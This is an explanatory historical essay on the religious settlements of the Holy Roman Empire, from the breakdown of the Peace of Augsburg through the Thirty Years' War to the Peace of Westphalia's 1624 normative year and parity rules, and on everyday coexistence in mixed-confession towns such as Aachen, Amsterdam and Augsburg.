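Catholics upheld the reservation in the Cologne War, but only with a foreign army. In northern Germany, Protestant princes took over several bishoprics with little trouble, calling themselves "administrators", because no strong Catholic power was near enough to stop them, so whether the rule applied to a bishopric depended largely on its neighbours.

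### Princes outside the peace

The growth of the Reformed church created a different problem, because the peace protected only Catholics and adherents of the Augsburg Confession. Frederick III, elector of the Palatinate, adopted Reformed teaching in the early 1560s but maintained that he still adhered to the Confession.

This had some basis, because Philip Melanchthon, who wrote the Confession, had revised its article on the Lord's Supper in 1540 in a way that many Calvinists could accept. At the Diet of 1566 the Lutheran princes disliked Frederick's theology but would not help the emperor outlaw him. He stayed in power, though he had no secure right to be a Calvinist.

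Other princes followed him, including the landgrave of Hesse-Kassel in 1605 and the elector of Brandenburg in 1613. These princes had more to fear than the Lutherans from a strict reading of the text, and the Palatinate became the leader of the more militant Protestants. The estates of 1555 had written no procedure for admitting a new confession because they expected the number of confessions to fall to one.

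### How the Empire lost its referees

A vague agreement can work for a long time if both sides accept someone's decision in doubtful cases. The Imperial Chamber Court could decide such cases, but it needed supervision. Every year a rotating commission of estates inspected the court and reviewed contested judgments.

In 1588 Magdeburg, an archbishopric under a Protestant administrator, was due to take its turn on the inspection commission. If Catholics let the administrator sit, they would in effect be recognising him as archbishop, which the reservation forbade, so Emperor Rudolf II cancelled the inspection. The yearly inspections did not resume, and requests for review piled up.

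In the Four Monasteries dispute, Catholic religious houses sued a count, a margrave, an imperial knight and the city of Strasbourg for taking or interfering with their property. The court ruled for the religious houses. This alarmed other Protestants, because many of them held monasteries that their families had taken after 1552 and could lose them under the same reasoning.

A standing committee of the Diet tried to review the four judgments in 1600 and 1601. The Palatinate, Brandenburg and Brunswick feared that the committee's Catholic majority would confirm the judgments, so they walked out. The court went on hearing ordinary cases, but both sides no longer trusted any one body to review a judgment about religion.

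Heckel traces this failure to the design of the Diet, whose pre-Reformation rules the estates left unchanged in 1555. The Diet voted by colleges of electors, princes and cities rather than by confession, so a Catholic majority could decide what an agreement between Catholics and Protestants meant. He considers an agreed procedure for religious disputes the most urgent reform of the period, but the Empire did not get one until 1648.

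### Donauwörth and the Diet of 1608

Plaintiffs could also go to the Aulic Council, the Empire's other supreme court. The emperor appointed its members, most of them Catholics, so it was quicker than the Chamber Court, but Protestants trusted it much less.

Donauwörth was a small imperial city on the Danube with a Lutheran majority and a Catholic minority gathered around a monastery. In April 1606 a Protestant crowd attacked the monks' procession. The Catholics had a good complaint under §27. The Aulic Council outlawed the city in 1607, and Rudolf gave the job of enforcing the sentence to Duke Maximilian of Bavaria, a Catholic neighbour. The job should have gone to the Lutheran duke of Württemberg, who headed the regional league of estates to which the city belonged. Maximilian occupied Donauwörth, kept it as security for his expenses, and had the Catholic clergy convert it.

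The offence was real, but the punishment turned a Lutheran city into a Bavarian and Catholic one. Protestants concluded that a verdict under the peace could now be used to take territory.

The Diet met at Regensburg a few weeks later. Rudolf wanted money for defence against the Ottomans, and Protestants asked the Diet to confirm the peace of 1555 first. The Catholic estates would agree only if Protestants returned the church property they had taken since 1555. The Palatinate led a walkout, and for the first time a Diet broke up without passing any resolutions. Another failed in 1613, and Brady notes that no more met before the war.

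Princes who could not rely on courts or Diets turned to armed alliances. Several Protestant rulers formed the Protestant Union under the Palatinate in May 1608, and Maximilian organised the Catholic League the following year. Both alliances described themselves as defenders of the Empire's laws.

### From Prague to the Edict of Restitution

The war began over a different settlement, a 1609 charter called the Letter of Majesty, in which Rudolf had granted the Protestants of Bohemia freedom of worship. A dispute about churches they had built on land the Catholic clergy claimed led to the revolt of May 1618, when Protestant nobles threw two of the king's governors and a secretary out of a window of Prague Castle.

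In 1619 the rebels deposed their Catholic king, Ferdinand, and chose Frederick V of the Palatinate to replace him. Two days later Ferdinand became Emperor Ferdinand II. The Protestant Union declined to fight for Frederick in Bohemia, and Lutheran Saxony sided with the emperor. Frederick lost the Battle of White Mountain in 1620, and Ferdinand then cancelled the Letter of Majesty. Heckel observes that Protestants elsewhere could see from this what might happen to their own rights after a Catholic victory.

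By 1629 Ferdinand's armies controlled most of Germany, and that March he issued the Edict of Restitution. It ordered Protestants to give back all church property they had taken since 1552. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Catholic Triumph*, full enforcement would have meant restoring more than a dozen prince-bishoprics and some 500 monasteries.

Ferdinand maintained that he was only applying the clear meaning of the peace. His edict decided one disputed question after another in the Catholics' favour:

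- The reservation was binding, because the Protestant estates had sworn to keep the whole text.
- Monasteries belonged to God and the church, so a prince's duty to protect them gave him no right to close them.
- The *Declaratio Ferdinandea* was invalid. If the peace had given subjects religious freedom, nobody would have needed to petition for a separate declaration.
- Calvinists had no protection at all.

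Some of this was legally sound, especially on the reservation. But Ferdinand was a party to the dispute, and he had decided it without the Diet, told the Chamber Court to judge accordingly, and sent commissioners to collect the property. According to the encyclopedia entry *Restitution, Edict of*, he also let the new owners expel people who would not become Catholics.

Ferdinand had overreached, because Catholic princes liked getting monasteries back but did not want an emperor who could make law alone. In 1630 the electors forced him to dismiss his best general, Albrecht von Wallenstein. Sweden invaded that summer, and Catholic France openly entered the war against him in 1635. He was again in serious danger, which once more made concessions to heretics the lesser evil. That year he made peace with Saxony and gave up enforcing the edict, after most of the theologians he consulted advised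 him that he could.

The war lasted until 1648. Most current estimates put the number of dead, including civilians, at about 4.5 million to 8 million. Far more died of disease and hunger than in battle. The Empire probably lost between 15 and 35 percent of its people, with much heavier losses in parts of central and north-eastern Germany. The range is wide because parish records have gaps and some of the missing had fled, not died. The failure of the Peace of Augsburg doesn't account for all of these deaths, since Sweden, France and Spain were also fighting for territory and power.

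### Was the peace flawed from the start?

Kohnle's handbook chapter stresses the omissions and ambiguities of the peace and the many conflicts they produced. Wolgast notes that twelve Diets met between the peace and the Thirty Years' War, and that arguments about what the peace meant dominated them. Most of the questions Ferdinand II claimed to answer in 1629 were already open in 1555.

But 63 years of general peace are hard to explain on this account alone. bavarikon (2016), an online collection of Bavarian sources, credits the settlement with securing peace for decades as well as contributing to later conflict. Heckel finds it astonishing that the peace held for two generations. France went through eight religious wars in the same period, and its treaties often broke down almost immediately. Even the fighting over Cologne, where the imperial crown was at stake, did not spread to the rest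 of Germany.

The timing fits better with the failure of the courts and the Diet. Most princes put up with an unclear text as long as they expected a tolerable verdict, or at least a long delay. After 1601 they had less reason to, and within eight years they had formed rival alliances. But the institutions failed because of questions the text had left open. Disputes over the reservation stopped the inspections, and disputes over monasteries stopped the reviews.

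The estates probably could not have agreed on a clearer treaty in 1555, since any definite answer about the bishoprics would have driven one side away. They might have agreed on who would decide such questions later, and how, but they did not try very hard, perhaps because each side expected to be stronger by then.

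## What did the Peace of Westphalia change, and what did it leave unsolved?

The Peace of Westphalia of October 24, 1648 renewed the Peace of Augsburg and closed its worst gaps. A ruler who converted could no longer change the faith of his territory's churches to match his own, and the Diet could no longer settle religious disputes by majority vote. Reformed Protestants gained the same protection as Catholics and Lutherans. The settlement did not protect other faiths, and its protections did not extend to most of the emperor's own lands.

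Emperor Ferdinand III, whose father had issued the Edict of Restitution, made two treaties, one with Sweden at Osnabrück and one with France at Münster. The Osnabrück treaty contains the religious rules, nearly all of them in Article V.

### A date in place of a doctrine

The negotiators chose 1624 as the *normative year*, making the state of worship and church property on January 1 of that year binding. Whoever had held a monastery on that day was to get it back, and a congregation that had worshipped publicly in 1624 could continue to do so. §26 preserved the 1624 proportions of Catholics and Lutherans in religious houses and hospitals where they had lived together.

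A date is much easier to compromise on than a principle, because each side can give up a few years without giving up any doctrine. In a review of *Ein „Medium zum Frieden“*, Ralf-Peter Fuchs's history of the rule, Achim Landwehr (2012) suggests that the rule replaced the question of what was true with the question of what came first. He traces the idea to a meeting of the electors in 1630, which discussed 1555 as a possible date. A year later the Lutheran elector of Saxony proposed 1620. Catholics flatly refused, but other Protestant princes began to take the idea seriously.

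Everyone understood how much land each side stood to gain or lose from each proposed date, though the negotiators avoided mentioning it to each other. *Normaljahrsverhandlung als dissimulatorische Interessenvertretung* (Fuchs 2015) describes the talks between Saxony and Emperor Ferdinand II in 1634 and 1635. Ferdinand was ready to accept March 6, 1629, the day of his Edict of Restitution. One of his son's advisers, the head of the Teutonic Order, wanted the day of the Swedish invasion in July 1630 instead, because Catholics had recovered much more land by then.

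Saxony asked for 1612 as the reference year, which would have restored the religious freedoms of Bohemia's Protestants. The emperor's envoys replied that conditions in Bohemia before the war were one of its main causes, so it made little sense to restore them. The Saxons answered that the Bohemian exiles would start new wars if they could not go home. Both sides eventually compromised after insisting that they could not. Fuchs compares this to an exchange of gifts, in which each ruler could present a concession as a sacrifice for peace as long as the other made one too. In the Peace of Prague of 1635, they agreed on November 12, 1627, as the reference date for a term of forty years, but the war went on and the date had no effect.

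At Westphalia the Protestants wanted 1618 as the reference year and the Catholics preferred 1627. The negotiators chose 1624. By the start of that year Catholic armies had conquered Bohemia and the Palatinate but not yet northern Germany. The date therefore let Protestants keep most of the northern church lands they had held before the war, while Catholics kept much of what they had regained further south. Yet Christophe Duhamelle (2010), in another review of Fuchs's book, notes that nobody knows exactly why 1624 was chosen. One possibility he mentions is that neither side had proposed it at first, so neither had worked out in detail what it stood to gain.

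If that is right, the parties found it easier to agree because they didn't know exactly what they would lose. A party that knows which monasteries it will lose has a reason to hold out for another year. A full inventory might also have taken longer than anyone could bear after three decades of war.

Like the peace of 1555, the 1624 rule was to last forever unless the churches reunited, so neither side could now expect to reopen the question after forty years with a larger army.

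### What happened when a ruler converted

In a hypothetical duchy with forty parishes, thirty-eight had Lutheran churches and two had Catholic ones in 1624. In 1700 the duke became a Catholic.

Under the Peace of Augsburg, the duke could have handed all thirty-eight Lutheran churches to Catholic priests. After 1648 he could not, because under §31 the Lutheran subjects of a Catholic ruler kept whatever public or private worship they had in 1624, along with everything that belonged to it. The duke could still hear Mass in his own chapel and favour Catholics at court, but the thirty-eight churches stayed Lutheran and the other two stayed Catholic.

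Saxony came close to this case. Its elector, Augustus the Strong, became a Catholic in 1697 so that he could be elected king of Poland. Saxony remained Lutheran and even kept its place at the head of the Protestant estates in the Diet.

So the right to a church had moved from the ruler to the congregation. This made a prince's marriage, death or conversion matter less, but a conversion could still alter the balance among the electors, and a hostile duke could still make his subjects' lives unpleasant in many ways without closing their churches.

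The rule was just as rigid when subjects converted. If a whole Lutheran village in the duchy became Catholic in 1710, it gained no right to a Catholic parish church, because it had not had one in 1624. The religious map of 1624 would also bind the duke's grandson, even though the duke himself was born after that year.

Article VII was a little more flexible for rulers who switched between the Lutheran and Reformed churches. If a community followed its lord into his new religion, it could set up its own worship at its own expense with his consent, and his successors could not take it away. But members of the church's governing board and professors of theology and philosophy had to belong to the religion generally professed there, so a Reformed prince could not convert a Lutheran territory by appointing the people who trained its pastors.

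§15 set a separate rule for church princes. It kept the ecclesiastical reservation of 1555, under which a Catholic archbishop who became Lutheran lost his office and lands, and applied it equally to a Lutheran archbishop who became Catholic. The convert kept his honour and did not have to repay income he had already spent. Lutherans had objected to the reservation when it could only deprive them of land, but the new version also protected their bishoprics.

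The negotiators could not agree which side should have the bishopric of Osnabrück, so they arranged for a Catholic bishop and a Protestant prince of the house of Brunswick to take turns holding it.

### Could a ruler still expel dissenters?

The normative year protected people who had enjoyed some form of worship in 1624. Many dissenters had not, and others adopted their beliefs later. Two sections of Article V seem to contradict each other on how to treat these people.

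Under §34, dissenters were to be "patiently tolerated" and have freedom of conscience. They could pray privately at home, attend public services in a neighbouring territory as often as they wished, and send their children to schools of their own confession abroad or hire tutors. Under §36, however, a dissenter who chose to leave, or whose lord *ordered* him to, could sell his property or have relatives manage it, and could return without a passport to look after his affairs.

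Many summaries include one section and omit the other. The introduction to the treaty in German History in Documents and Images says the peace cancelled rulers' right to make subjects choose between conformity and emigration. A short Library of Congress account of the treaties says princes could force their subjects to conform, except for Protestants who had practised their religion in 1624.

§34 and §36 are consistent if §34 covers dissenters while they stay and §36 covers the terms on which they leave. If §34 had given them a right to remain, the treaty would not have needed rules for expelling them. A ruler could still expel people who had no rights dating from 1624, but he could not force them to convert, and he had to let them pray at home until they left. §37 gave them at least five years to leave if they already lived there when the peace was published, and at least three if they converted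 afterwards.

| What the dissenters had in 1624 | What they could do after 1648 | Could the ruler expel them for their religion? |
|---|---|---|
| Public worship in a church | Continue it | No |
| Private worship, usually with a clergyman but without a public church | Continue it | No |
| Neither, including people who converted later | Pray at home, worship across the border, teach their children their own faith | Yes, with years of notice and their property |

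While they stayed, §35 gave all of these people some protection in ordinary life. Neighbours could not shut them out of guilds, inheritances, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion, or charge extra for their funerals.

The Peace of Westphalia improved on the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, under which dissenters' only secure right was to sell their property and leave. It was still far from religious freedom. A Catholic weaver in a Lutheran town might live there undisturbed for forty years and then have to leave because a more devout duke came to power.

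### Who was left out

Article VII gave the Reformed the same rights as Catholics and Lutherans. The Latin text describes them as a group among the adherents of the Augsburg Confession, which Frederick III of the Palatinate had claimed to follow in the 1560s. This description let the Empire protect three churches while its constitution still referred to two religions.

The next clause said that no religion other than Catholicism, Lutheranism and Calvinism was to be "accepted or tolerated" in the Empire. Anabaptists and other small groups depended on rulers who were willing to ignore this. Some rulers did, particularly where war had emptied the villages. Jews lived under older, separate privileges. The negotiators had corrected the earlier omission of Calvinism, which helped cause the war, but they provided no way to admit a fourth church.

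The largest exception was for the Habsburgs. Article IV let their exiled subjects return if they obeyed the local laws, which forbade Protestant worship in most Habsburg lands. Property the emperor had confiscated from them before they joined Sweden or France stayed with its new owners. Protestants in Bohemia therefore got an amnesty, but they did not get back their churches or, in most cases, their estates.

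Silesia was a partial exception. Some of its dukes and the city of Breslau kept Lutheran worship, and Lutherans elsewhere in Silesia could build one church outside the walls of each of three towns. Protestant nobles in Lower Austria could stay but had to leave the province to attend a service. Ferdinand III agreed to limit what other princes could do to their subjects, but he accepted almost no such limits in the lands he ruled directly. Sweden and the German Protestants gave way because they would otherwise have had to keep fighting for people who had lost their war in 1620.

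### How to decide without a majority

Before the war, Catholic majorities in the Diet and quarrels over the courts had left Protestants with no institution they trusted to settle disputes. The peace addressed this through *parity*, the formal equality of the confessions in an institution regardless of their numbers. §1 required exact and mutual equality between the estates of both religions. Four mixed cities, including Augsburg, had to divide their public offices equally.

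Under §52, a majority vote could no longer decide religious matters, or any other matter on which the estates split into a Catholic and a Protestant party. The two parties had to reach a friendly agreement instead. Jurists called this procedure *itio in partes*, "going into parts".

Suppose Catholics held 60 of 100 votes and wanted the Diet to award them a disputed monastery. Before 1648 they would have won. After 1648 the Protestants could insist that the two religious bodies debate the question separately. The proposal would then pass only if both bodies accepted it, so the 40 Protestant votes would carry as much weight as the 60 Catholic ones.

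This rule often produced deadlock, as such rules usually do. But deadlock was less dangerous than in 1608, because if the two bodies could not agree about the monastery, it now stayed with whoever had held it in 1624. The normative year and the *itio in partes* would each have been much weaker alone. The date would not have protected anyone for long if a majority could reinterpret it, and a veto with no date to fall back on would have left possession to whoever had soldiers nearby.

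But §52 did not define which matters were religious, and the Protestant estates maintained that they could decide this for themselves. That gave them a possible veto over almost anything, and Prussia used it in eighteenth-century disputes that had little to do with worship. The Diet rarely split formally, because the threat of a split was usually enough to get a proposal dropped. The negotiators also failed to agree on whether majorities should decide taxes, and left that question to the next Diet.

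The treaty set up a similar balance in the imperial courts. According to its German text in *Instrumentum Pacis Osnabrugensis*, the Imperial Chamber Court was to have fifty judges under its presiding officers, 26 nominated by Catholics (including two by the emperor) and 24 by Protestants. Equal numbers of Catholic and Protestant judges would hear cases between Catholic and Protestant estates. The emperor was to appoint enough Protestants to the Aulic Council to allow the same there. Duhamelle reports that the emperor promised this only half-heartedly and did not introduce parity in that court, and Protestant princes trusted it less and less.

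### The pope's protest

Pope Innocent X thought the negotiators had no right to give away church land or to grant heretics permanent protection. His envoy at Münster, Fabio Chigi, helped mediate between the Catholic powers but protested against the religious terms. In the brief *Zelo Domus Dei*, dated November 1648 and published in 1650, Innocent declared those terms "null, void, invalid, iniquitous, unjust, damnable".

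The signatories had expected protests against the religious terms. §1 voided in advance any protest, "be he clergyman or layman, whether within or outside the Empire" who made it, and Article XVII ruled out objections based on church law or agreements with popes. Steiger notes in *Concrete Peace and General Order* that the Osnabrück treaty counted nearly all the rulers of Europe, down to the prince of Transylvania, among the beneficiaries of the peace, and left out only the pope and the sultan.

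Pope Innocent X condemned the treaty, but Catholic princes did not go back to war over it. The condemnation let him record that his church had never agreed to legalise heresy, while the princes went on living next to Lutherans. This probably suited both the pope and the princes better than arguing over whether he approved.

The peace did not require anyone to think better of the other religion. Under §50, magistrates had to stop people from attacking the peace itself in sermons or books, but a pastor could accept the treaty and still tell his congregation that the Mass was idolatry.

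### Getting rulers to comply

Officials found the normative year harder to apply than it looked. Duhamelle lists some of the questions they met, including whether the state of religion in 1624 meant what the ruler had wanted, who had controlled the church buildings, or how ordinary people had worshipped. Sweden long argued for the last of these but seldom got its way. Commissioners questioned local people about events a generation earlier and received contradictory answers. One body in Nuremberg demanded the restitution of the county of Veldenz two months after the county had been restored.

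Several authorities competed to supervise the restitutions. The most effective was the assembly at Nuremberg that was arranging the Swedish army's withdrawal. The Swedish commander made withdrawal depend on progress with the restitutions, which gave everyone a strong reason to hurry, since the Swedes were living at German expense. Even so, the lists the two sides presented in 1651 contained 119 disputed cases, of which only 31 counted as solved. The Diet took over in 1654 and achieved almost nothing. In 1709 Protestants were still asking for a new restitution commission.

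Only a minority of cases followed the rule of 1624 to the letter, and local people often agreed on other terms. Negotiators divided the parishes of Osnabrück in 1650 according to who held them at the time, and the duchies of Jülich and Cleves used 1651 as the reference date. Duhamelle, following Fuchs, thinks the rule still mattered as a pledge of good faith and a standard to which people could appeal. Its authority grew in the eighteenth century, though by then hardly anyone could have said what had happened in 1624.

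The peace included a guarantee for disputes that the courts could not settle. Article XVII obliged every party to defend the peace against anyone, whatever his religion. An injured party first had to try negotiation or the law. If three years passed without a solution, all the other parties had to help him, by force if necessary. France and Sweden were parties, which gave these foreign kingdoms a legal claim to enforce the constitution of the Empire.

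The treaties contain no general principle of sovereignty, although Westphalia is popularly thought to have created a world of sovereign states that stay out of each other's affairs. The princes' authority over their territories was largely an old right that the peace confirmed, and it stopped well short of independence. In *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001), Andreas Osiander rejected the popular account. He argued that France and Sweden had fought to weaken the Habsburgs and enlarge their own power, not to free themselves from an emperor who threatened their independence. He blamed later writers, especially from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, for reading the states of their own time back into 1648.

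The treaty text supports Osiander on the main points. Article VIII let the estates make foreign alliances, but not against the emperor, the Empire or the peace. Steiger agrees that the estates remained subject to imperial law and imperial courts, and that the treaties set up no general order for Europe. But he gives 1648 a larger role than Osiander does, because the powers made peace as legal equals with no pope or emperor above them. He sees the treaties as confirming a long movement towards sovereignty.

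In a review of Patrick Milton's *Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500–1780*, Close (2024) reports Milton's argument that the peace made intervention in German territories more likely because it gave France and Sweden a ready-made reason to intervene. Milton also credits the treaties with helping to establish minority rights that foreign powers could enforce.

The guarantee depended largely on whether the guarantor had a strong army and was willing to send it. The best example is from Silesia. In 1707 Charles XII of Sweden was camped in Saxony with a large army while the emperor was fighting France. Charles demanded better treatment for Silesian Lutherans, and the emperor agreed at Altranstädt to return more than a hundred churches. Two years later Russia destroyed Charles's army at Poltava, and Sweden could no longer do much for anyone in Germany.

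### Three later crises

France was the first guarantor to break the religious terms. During its wars of the 1680s and 1690s, it occupied parts of the Rhineland and introduced Catholic worship there. When it returned these places under the Peace of Ryswick in 1697, its envoys added a last-minute clause requiring that Catholic worship stay as it then was. In almost 2,000 places, this clause replaced the religious arrangements of 1624 with those that existed under French occupation.

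The emperor accepted the clause, and most Protestant envoys refused to sign. But the Empire had been fighting France for nine years, and the Protestants could not hope to remove the clause by force without the emperor's help. By 1702 the Empire was at war with France again. Open revolt would have helped Louis XIV, who was a greater danger to most Protestant princes than a few hundred priests. The Protestants avoided a religious war by letting the clause stand, and the peacemakers kept it when they renewed the 1697 treaty in 1714.

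They did better in the Palatinate. A Catholic branch of the ruling family inherited this largely Reformed territory in 1685, and one of its electors opened the Reformed churches to Catholics. Prussia negotiated a division of the churches in 1705. In 1719 Elector Charles Philip seized the Reformed half of Heidelberg's Church of the Holy Spirit, which a wall separated from the Catholic half. He also banned the Heidelberg Catechism, the main Reformed statement of belief, because it called the Mass an "accursed idolatry" and carried his coat of arms on its title page.

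The Protestant estates complained to the emperor, but the stronger ones acted without waiting for his answer. That November, a British diplomat reported that Prussia had closed the Catholic church at Minden. Hanover and Hesse-Kassel took similar measures. George I, king of Great Britain and elector of Hanover, sent an envoy to Heidelberg. Patrick Milton's *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* (2016) uses the dispute to examine how far legal and diplomatic procedures could calm such conflicts. Milton suggests that Protestants had perhaps been quieter in an earlier quarrel because the Empire was then at war with France and protest might have looked disloyal.

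The reprisals were illegal, because Article XVII forbade estates to pursue their rights by force, and Emperor Charles VI regarded them as such. But he also told the elector to give the church back. Charles Philip did so in 1720, and moved his court to Mannheim in annoyance. Several things made this outcome easier. The Protestants had closed churches rather than invading anyone, and could reopen them as soon as the elector yielded. No Catholic power wanted to fight for half a church in Heidelberg. The emperor was also allied with Britain against Spain, and a British fleet had recently destroyed a Spanish one in his interest.

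Law was only part of the reason this dispute ended. The elector gave in after his opponents broke the rules, and a ruler with no foreign powers to fear might have kept the church. But the law gave both sides a definite place to stop. Protestants wanted particular rights restored, not the elector removed, and he could obey his emperor without admitting that his enemies had beaten him.

Salzburg was a harder case because the treaty partly supported the persecutor. Thousands of Protestants lived in the mountain valleys of this Catholic archbishopric, mostly in secret, and they had no rights under the treaty's 1624 baseline. In 1731 many declared their faith openly. That November Archbishop Leopold Anton von Firmian published an order expelling them. People without property had eight days to leave, and property owners had at most three months.

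§36 of the treaty allowed Archbishop Firmian to expel his Protestant subjects, but §37 entitled them to at least three years to leave. Firmian claimed that he was punishing rebels, not dissenters, and that the treaty therefore did not apply. The Protestant estates protested, and Emperor Charles VI urged him to be more lenient. Charles needed Protestant votes in the Diet because he wanted the Empire to guarantee his daughter's inheritance of the Habsburg lands. Firmian gave property owners some extra months, but far less than three years.

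About 20,000 people left. In February 1732 Frederick William I of Prussia offered them land in East Prussia, where plague had killed a large part of the population about twenty years earlier, and most of them went there. He gained thousands of farmers and the admiration of Protestant Europe, and he had little reason to fight for the exiles' return. Firmian got the Catholic territory he wanted. The exiles lost their farms, which many had to sell cheaply, and some died on the journey.

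## How did people of hostile confessions share a town?

Territorial division never separated Catholics and Protestants as neatly as the treaties suggest. The historian Benjamin Kaplan, in *Religieuze ontmoetingen in de grensgebieden van vroegmodern Europa*, argues that many more Europeans, perhaps millions, lived among people of another faith than scholars used to assume. Few people in the Calvinist Palatinate, for example, lived more than fifteen kilometres from Lutheran land. In some places, people of two or more confessions lived on the same streets.

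### Walking to church in another country

Dissenters who lived near a border could walk across it on Sunday, attend a service that was illegal at home, and return the same day. German speakers called this *Auslauf*, or "walking out". In the Privacy Studies Podcast interview *Cunegonde Interrupts a Baptism Ceremony* (2022), Kaplan traces the practice to Swiss Protestants in the 1530s, more than a century before the Peace of Westphalia made it a right.

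One well-documented route ran from Aachen, a German imperial city, to the Dutch village of Vaals, about an hour's walk away. Most people in Aachen were Protestant by the late sixteenth century, and Protestants twice took over the city government. Spanish troops restored Catholic rule in 1614, and Protestant worship was illegal from then until the end of the eighteenth century. A few hundred Protestants remained in the city. Some were major textile merchants and others made copper goods, so the Catholic magistrates had good economic reasons to let them stay.

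In 1649 the Dutch government appointed two Reformed ministers to Vaals, one to preach in German and the other in French, although the village had no Protestants. A Catholic inspector reported in 1658 that "there are no heretics because they only come here from Aachen", according to Richter (2017), in *Coping with Religious Diversity in Everyday Life*. The Dutch later paid most of the cost of a handsome Reformed church a hundred metres from Aachen's territory. By 1750 the centre of Vaals had ten or twelve houses and the churches of five religious groups.

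Kaplan points out that the Protestants who walked out of Aachen to worship both ignored the border and confirmed it. They refused to worship as the city required, but by leaving they accepted that they could not worship in their own way inside it. The magistrates could tell themselves, and God, that no heretical service took place on their land. The Protestants had to walk a long way through woods where Catholics sometimes attacked them.

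### The church in the attic

Catholics, and Protestants who disagreed with the official Reformed Church, could not worship openly in Dutch cities. Word&Way's *Our Lord in the Attic* describes how Jan Hartman, a wealthy Catholic merchant in Amsterdam, turned the top three floors of his canal house into a church in the early 1660s. From the street, the building looked like any other house. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Birth of Religious Toleration*, which summarises two of Kaplan's essays, counts twenty Catholic house churches in Amsterdam in 1700, six Mennonite ones, and four belonging to other groups.

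Thirty congregations could not meet every week without their neighbours noticing. Kaplan argues the arrangement worked because the neighbours pretended not to notice. The pretence let people "tolerate knowingly what they could not bring themselves to accept fully", and act as if the town were still a single religious community. In the podcast interview he links this to townspeople's fear that God would punish them all for idolatry they had openly allowed. As long as ministers and magistrates did not officially notice the Mass next door, they did not have to choose between stopping it and sharing the guilt.

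People feared that God would punish them for consenting to idolatry. Although God could presumably see worship held in an attic, they could more easily deny consenting to it if nobody had asked them to approve it.

Money is a simpler explanation, though probably not a complete one. National Catholic Reporter notes that trading cities such as Amsterdam did not want to burden Catholic merchants, and that Catholics often paid local officials to leave them alone. But a city that cared only about money could have charged Catholics for permission to build a proper church, so the insistence on a plain house front suggests that appearances mattered too. Hidden churches gave their members less security than the Peace of Westphalia gave a German congregation, because an official who had never admitted that a church existed had made no promise to protect it.

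### When worship came into the street

Some worship was impossible to hide, so rulers restricted it. Everyone in a town could hear church bells, and when the emperor let Silesian Lutherans build three churches after 1648, he forbade bells and towers. Funerals had to pass through the streets, and in the 1660s the French crown ordered Protestants to bury their dead at dawn or nightfall, when few Catholics would be about.

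Processions caused more trouble because they claimed the streets for one faith. In May 1627, after the emperor had made Prague Catholic again by force, monks carried in the body of Saint Norbert, which they had brought from Lutheran Magdeburg. Any Protestants left in the city would have found the procession hard to ignore. Ivanič, in *Religion in the streets*, describes a drummer and eight trumpeters on horseback at the front, and twenty flags with scenes from the saint's life.

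In Aachen, a Protestant who met a procession carrying the Sacrament would cause offence whether or not they showed reverence. Catholics believed the consecrated bread was the body of Christ, so they saw keeping a hat on as an insult to God. Most Protestants thought bowing to the bread was idolatry. Richter reports that a church court tried Protestants for failing to show reverence and usually banished people convicted of such offences. In Donauwörth, a Protestant attack on a procession in 1606 had led to Bavaria taking the whole city.

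Private worship also caused trouble when it drew a crowd. English Catholics worshipped in the chapels that Catholic ambassadors kept in their London residences. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the authorities and local people clashed with embassy staff over this from the 1560s to the 1650s, sometimes violently. The English also had a political reason to be suspicious, since the Spanish ambassador was involved in a plot in 1583 to restore Catholicism.

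### Two congregations under one roof

Some congregations took turns using the same church, an arrangement Germans called a *Simultaneum*. After 1648 the Dutch ordered this in disputed borderlands wherever a village with a Reformed minister had only one church. At St Paul's in Vaals, the Catholics held Mass first. The Reformed covered the crosses and statues of saints with blankets before their own service. The priest kept the Sacrament in a cupboard at his house so that nobody could desecrate it.

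The two congregations had not chosen this arrangement. It arose because Spain and the Dutch Republic both claimed the district, and neither could yet exclude the other's church. In 1661 they divided the district. Spain banned Protestants from its part, while the Dutch expelled the Catholic priests from theirs and gave St Paul's to the German-speaking Reformed alone.

Local officials softened the result a little. When Aachen and the Dutch disputed the exact border in 1663, they agreed on a line that ran through the Catholic priest's house. The priest could keep the house and his income, and Aachen let the Reformed minister of Vaals live in the city.

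Sharing sometimes continued after one side gained control. Catholics and Lutherans in the Saxon city of Bautzen have shared a cathedral since the sixteenth century, with a screen between their parts. Sharing required a good deal of cooperation between people who each thought the other was misusing the building.

### Augsburg's invisible frontier

Augsburg tried to share power as well as space. Szepesi identifies four Swabian cities that kept two confessions up to the Peace of Westphalia and beyond: Augsburg, Biberach, Dinkelsbühl and Ravensburg. The peace divided their offices equally between the two confessions. When three officials in Augsburg shared a job, two were Catholic and one was Lutheran in the first year, and two were Lutheran and one was Catholic in the next.

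In *Die unsichtbare Grenze* ("The Invisible Frontier", 1991), the historian Étienne François studied how Catholics and Lutherans shared a town between 1648 and 1806. He found that religion made little difference to ordinary business. The two groups did not live in separate quarters. Well-off Lutherans employed Catholic servants, and customers chose craftsmen by price, so Protestants produced Catholic prayer books. Lutherans were more common among the highest taxpayers and Catholics in the middle ranks.

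Parity also protected each side when its numbers fell. Augsburg had three Lutherans for every Catholic in 1635, but only two Lutherans for every three Catholics by the early nineteenth century. The change came mainly from migration, since the two groups had similar patterns of births and deaths. Many newcomers came from the surrounding Catholic countryside. Because Lutherans kept half the offices under parity, they had less reason than under majority rule to treat each Catholic farmhand who moved to the city as a future voter against them.

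François placed the "invisible frontier" in families and customs. Catholics and Lutherans gave their children different names, wore different clothes and decorated their houses differently. They seldom intermarried or converted, and they came to regard each other as foreigners within the same city. Luebke also notes that marriages between the confessions were historically rare in Germany, even in religiously mixed places.

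François could not say what percentage of people converted, and he probably underestimated the number, according to Holtz's (2017) review of *Crossing the Boundaries of Belief*. In that book, Duane Corpis followed converts across territorial borders and found more of them than François had. A study of one city would miss many converts because they had to leave home.

Augsburg may have been more relaxed before parity. The French writer Michel de Montaigne visited in 1580, and his diary, quoted in RETOPEA's *Michel de Montaigne on confessional parity*, records that mixed marriages took place daily and that the partner keener on the match took the other's faith. His innkeeper was a Catholic with a Protestant wife. Montaigne describes a very different city from the one François studied, though a traveller's impression is weak evidence.

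Under parity, every office belonged to a Catholic or a Lutheran, so a person's confession mattered politically and people had a new reason to guard the boundary between the two groups. *Lutheran Conversion and Confessional Contact in Augsburg* (2025) argues that after 1648 a conversion threatened the civic order as well as the convert's soul. But it also finds that the boundary had been growing stronger since 1555, because Lutherans feared that Catholics would take back Augsburg and Catholics worried about being a minority.

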